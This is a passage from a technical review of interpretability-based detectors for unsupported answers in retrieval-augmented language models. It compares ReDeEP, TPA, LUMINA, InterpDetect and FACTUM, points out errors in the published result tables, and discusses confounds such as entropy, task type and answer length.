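The table shows AUCs on RAGTruth. The method in the last row, from Yeh and colleagues, uses only the model's uncertainty about each token. With 450 test responses per model, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.02, so TPA's lead over LUMINA on the Llama 2 models is not conclusive. Its lead on Llama 3 8B is larger, but Lu and colleagues had no separate training responses for that model. They tuned the classifier's settings on all the available data before cross-validating, which let the test responses influence those settings.

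TPA also reached 0.9096 on Mistral-7B and 0.8236 on Qwen3-8B. The labels for Qwen3-8B came from Claude Opus 4.6, which had agreed with human annotators on 82% of 450 responses by Llama 2 7B. Sorting by part of speech raised F1 on RAGTruth by 1.8 to 4.6 percentage points compared with plain averages over all tokens. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of unsupported responses that the detector finds.

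LUMINA's best results are on HalluRAG, with AUCs of 0.9153 for Llama 2 7B, 0.9166 for Llama 2 13B and 0.9899 for Mistral-7B. ReDeEP scored between 0.68 and 0.79 there. But the precision figures imply that each model had only about 79 test answers, of which 20 were unsupported for Llama 2 7B, 12 for Llama 2 13B and 10 for Mistral-7B. At its best threshold for Mistral-7B, LUMINA found nine of the ten unsupported answers and wrongly flagged one supported answer. For Llama 2 7B, entropy alone reached an AUC of 0.9102, so LUMINA's two scores added almost nothing.

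### Scores from a model that did not write the answer

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed ReDeEP's two scores in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and used them to check the much stronger GPT-4.1 mini's answers to questions about companies' financial reports. A specialised detector marked unsupported text in 3,000 training responses, and Tan and colleagues kept a response only if at least one of two language-model judges agreed with the label. This filter left 1,852 responses with 7,799 sentences, and probably removed many of the hardest cases.

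The scores of copying heads had correlated with context use in Llama but did not in Qwen, so Tan and colleagues started from all 448 of Qwen's heads and all 28 of its FFNs. They trained a classifier on individual sentences and flagged a response if the classifier flagged any of its sentences.

| Detector | Precision on GPT-4.1 mini's answers (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterpDetect | 62.90 | 93.98 | 75.36 |
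| GPT-5 as judge | 91.67 | 66.27 | 76.92 |
| RAGAS, using GPT-4.1 | 75.29 | 77.11 | 76.19 |
| Qwen3-0.6B as judge | 78.79 | 31.33 | 44.83 |

InterpDetect's F1 of 75.36% is close to GPT-5's, but the two detectors make very different errors. The percentages imply that the test contained 83 unsupported answers and at least as many supported ones. InterpDetect found 78 of the 83 and wrongly flagged 46 supported answers. It could suit a system in which a person reviews every flag, but not one that blocks flagged answers automatically. Still, flagging every answer would give an F1 of at most 67%, so the scores do help detect unsupported answers, and they help much more than Qwen's own verdicts.

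This success suggests that the scores don't record how an answer was produced. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers, and Qwen3-0.6B's internals can't show whether GPT-4.1 mini recalled a figure from its weights. Tan and colleagues argue that a grounded answer should rely on the passage no matter which model reads the answer. More plausibly, Qwen's scores measure how well the answer's text fits the passage.

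Yeh and colleagues found something similar with LUMINA. On responses by Llama 3 8B, scores computed in Llama 2 7B detected unsupported content at least about as well as scores from Llama 3 8B itself. They present this as a practical advantage because it means open models can be used to check the output of closed ones. But if LUMINA measured how much the model that wrote the response used its own memory, one would expect that model's internal states to work best.

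### Citations and the role of feed-forward layers

FACTUM, from Dassen and colleagues, addresses the narrower task of predicting whether a cited document supports a claim, by examining the digit that identifies the document. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters wrote reports from up to 15 documents, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled the 873 citations in the final dataset. On 100 judgments, the larger model's labels agreed substantially with those of human assessors (an average kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

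Dassen and colleagues reduced each of their four scores to a single feature, such as an average or a trend across layers, and trained three kinds of classifier. Logistic regression did best, with AUCs of 0.715 for the smaller model and 0.737 for the larger. With the same classifier, ReDeEP's scores reached 0.668 and 0.536. The claimed improvement of "up to 37.5%" comes from comparing 0.737 with 0.536 on the larger model. Average token entropy, a simple measure of uncertainty that needs no training, scored 0.671 on that model, 0.066 below FACTUM. About two thirds of FACTUM's flags on the larger model were false alarms.

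A replication by Semmar and Sanjuan, *Réévaluation de FACTUM* (2026), gives more reason for doubt. They ran the method on the same two Llama models and on two of Mistral's Ministral models.

| Model | AUC in the original | AUC in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.715 | 0.571 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.737 | 0.529 |
| Ministral 3B | Not tested | 0.498 |
| Ministral 8B | Not tested | 0.477 |

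Semmar and Sanjuan's abstract calls FACTUM's trends largely reproducible on Llama, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model's own entropy did better, at 0.608. They mention sensitivity to implementation choices, so a difference in code could explain part of the gap. Their tables also contain an error. When Llama 2 7B is the outside judge, the baseline results for Llama-3.2-3B and both Ministral models are identical to four decimals, except that one baseline's recall changes while its precision and F1 do not. The replication is therefore a reason to treat the original AUCs with caution, but not conclusive evidence against them.

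FACTUM reports that FFNs write longer vectors at correct citations than at incorrect ones. This conflicts with a simple reading of ReDeEP, in which strong FFN activity should accompany errors. Dassen and colleagues conclude instead that stored knowledge can corroborate the retrieved passage.

Both findings can be true because they concern different quantities. ReDeEP averages changes in the provisional prediction over a whole response, while FACTUM measures the length of the FFN's output at a single digit. As in the worked example, two outputs of the same length can change the prediction by different amounts. The tasks also differ. A model can recall a fact from its weights and still cite a document that supports it, which counts as a correct citation.

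The statistical link that Sun and colleagues found between late FFNs and unsupported answers has the stronger support. It is based on human labels, Yeh and colleagues obtained similar AUCs when they ran ReDeEP, and Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in the later layers of Qwen3-0.6B. Dassen and colleagues have less data and a disappointing replication. But their objection to the causal explanation is reasonable however well their detector works, because neither score shows that an FFN retrieved a fact, let alone a wrong one.

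### Signals that reverse between models

Using SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's output among its input features, Lu and colleagues found that a large normalisation credit on numerals in TPA pointed to an unsupported answer for Llama 2 7B but a supported one for Llama 2 13B. They suggest that model size may be the reason for the difference.

However, SHAP measures how the classifier uses a feature, which depends on the other features available. TPA's seven credits for numerals add up to the average probability that the model gave to its numerals. If a classifier already uses the passage's credit and the FFNs' credit, the normalisation credit may serve mainly to correct them, and the direction of the correction could differ between two sets of responses. Comparing the average normalisation credit in supported and unsupported responses would show whether the signal itself reverses.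 The importance of other features also varies by model. The passage's credit for nouns was important for Llama 2 and Mistral, while Llama 3 8B's classifier relied most on the passage's credit for prepositions and similar words.

FACTUM's reversal concerns the pathway alignment score, which was lower at correct citations only in the larger model and only with logistic regression. Dassen and colleagues attribute the reversal to model size, but they also used the settings that worked best for each model, which were all heads and layers for the smaller one and only the top 25% for the larger one. The selected feature may also have been a trend across layers instead of an average, in which case a lower value would not mean a lower cosine overall.

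Each claim about size compares only two models, and FACTUM's two come from different Llama releases, so the evidence is too limited to establish an effect of size. Whether or not size matters, a detector weight fitted on one model may have the wrong sign on another.

### Errors in the published comparisons

Some of the reported rankings are based on mistakes. In their table of results on Dolly (AC), Lu and colleagues list ReDeEP's AUC for Llama 2 7B as 0.5136, but that number is ReDeEP's correlation with the labels. The correct AUC is 0.7949.

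| Model | ReDeEP's AUC in its own paper | "AUC" for ReDeEP in TPA's table | TPA's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7949 | 0.5136 | 0.7134 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.8420 | 0.5842 | 0.8159 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7354 | 0.3652 | 0.7608 |

The value for Llama 3 8B is also a correlation. The value for Llama 2 13B is close to the correlation of 0.5902 that Sun and colleagues report, so it may be a typing error or come from another version of the paper. The same mistake affects the other baselines that Lu and colleagues took from ReDeEP's table. One of them has an "AUC" of -0.0089, but an AUC cannot be negative.

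With the correct values, ReDeEP has the higher AUC on both Llama 2 models and TPA has the higher AUC on Llama 3 8B. Lu and colleagues' claim that TPA has a significant lead in AUC on Llama 2 13B therefore does not hold, although TPA's F1 there is higher, at 0.8075 against 0.7603. Dolly (AC) has only about 100 responses per model, which gives each AUC a standard error of roughly 0.04, and the data do not show which detector is better on Llama 2 13B.

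In ReDeEP's own table, four baselines (SelfCheckGPT, perplexity, entropy and an energy score) have identical results for Llama 2 7B and 13B, on both datasets and every measure. The two models wrote different responses, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong. This matters because these baselines represent the simple alternative of flagging answers when the model seems unsure. Sun and colleagues report an AUC of 0.5912 for entropy on RAGTruth for both models, but when Yeh and colleagues reran it, they got 0.6964 and 0.7677. ReDeEP scored 0.7273 and 0.8055 in the same tests, so its lead over entropy shrinks from 0.15–0.23 to 0.03–0.04.

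Some of the recall figures look wrong too. For perplexity on Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues report a recall of 0.519 and an F1 of 0.675. These imply a precision of 0.96, which is hard to believe for a score with an AUC of 0.51. The numbers would make sense if 0.519 were the precision. Yeh and colleagues' best threshold for the same baseline gave similar values, with a precision of 0.508 and a recall of 0.987, which amounts to flagging nearly everything.

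Flagging every Llama 2 7B response as unsupported gives an F1 of 0.669 on RAGTruth, because about half of them are. Many baselines in these tables score about the same and may have learned nothing. ReDeEP's 0.7190 and TPA's 0.7238 are real improvements, but only by about 0.05.

### Why detecting errors does not validate a decomposition

A detector succeeds if its score is higher for unsupported answers, whatever the reason. Sun and colleagues treat ReDeEP's performance as evidence that it separates stored knowledge from retrieved text, but at least three other explanations need ruling out.

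A model is more likely to make an error when its next-word prediction is uncertain, and this uncertainty can also raise the Parametric Knowledge Score even if no layer has recalled a fact. LUMINA's processing rate explicitly includes entropy, a measure of uncertainty. TPA's seven credits add up to the token's probability, which Lu and colleagues describe as an advantage because low probability is itself a warning sign. This may well help detection, but it also means that TPA could perform well even if its division of that probability among the seven sources were meaningless.

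A score could appear to detect unsupported responses when it only reflects the type of task. RAGTruth mixes three types. If 60% of the responses to one and 20% of the responses to another were unsupported, with equal numbers of responses to each, a score that depended only on the task could have an AUC of 0.71, close to several of the published results. LUMINA's scores do differ between tasks. In a sample of 50 unsupported responses that LUMINA missed, GPT-5 attributed 64% of the misses to LUMINA's generally low scores for summaries. Yeh and colleagues suggest evaluating each task separately, which would also rule out this explanation.

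**Answer length.** Longer answers have more opportunities for error, and several detectors are sensitive to length. InterpDetect flags a response if it flags any sentence, and its validation results imply a false-alarm rate of about 15% per sentence. If these errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 28% of supported two-sentence answers and 73% of eight-sentence ones. In TPA, the attention available to earlier response tokens grows as the response gets longer. TPA also records a zero for any part of speech missing from the response, so its classifiers can use the presence or absence of numerals as a signal.

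A perfect measure of where an answer came from could still be a poor detector of unsupported answers. Suppose that of 100 unsupported answers, 40 came from memory and 60 from misreading the passage, and that of 100 supported answers, 20 came from memory and happened to agree with the passage. A measure that identified every memory answer perfectly would have an AUC of only 0.60 for detecting unsupported ones. With these numbers, ReDeEP's AUC of 0.82 on Llama 2 13B would be too high to come from measuring the source alone.

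A researcher could measure what a score adds by fitting a classifier on only entropy, task and length, then checking how much the AUC rises within each task when the score is included. This would still test detection, and the number edits of Abbas and colleagues are better suited to testing the decomposition. Every claim they examined agreed with the retrieved passages before the edit, so a detector of unsupported answers would have nothing to detect on the unedited prompts. The edit then identified which claims the model had produced from memory. If the scores on the unedited prompts still separated those claims from the others, with entropy and length held equal, that would be evidence that the scores measure whether a claim came from memory or from the retrieved text.
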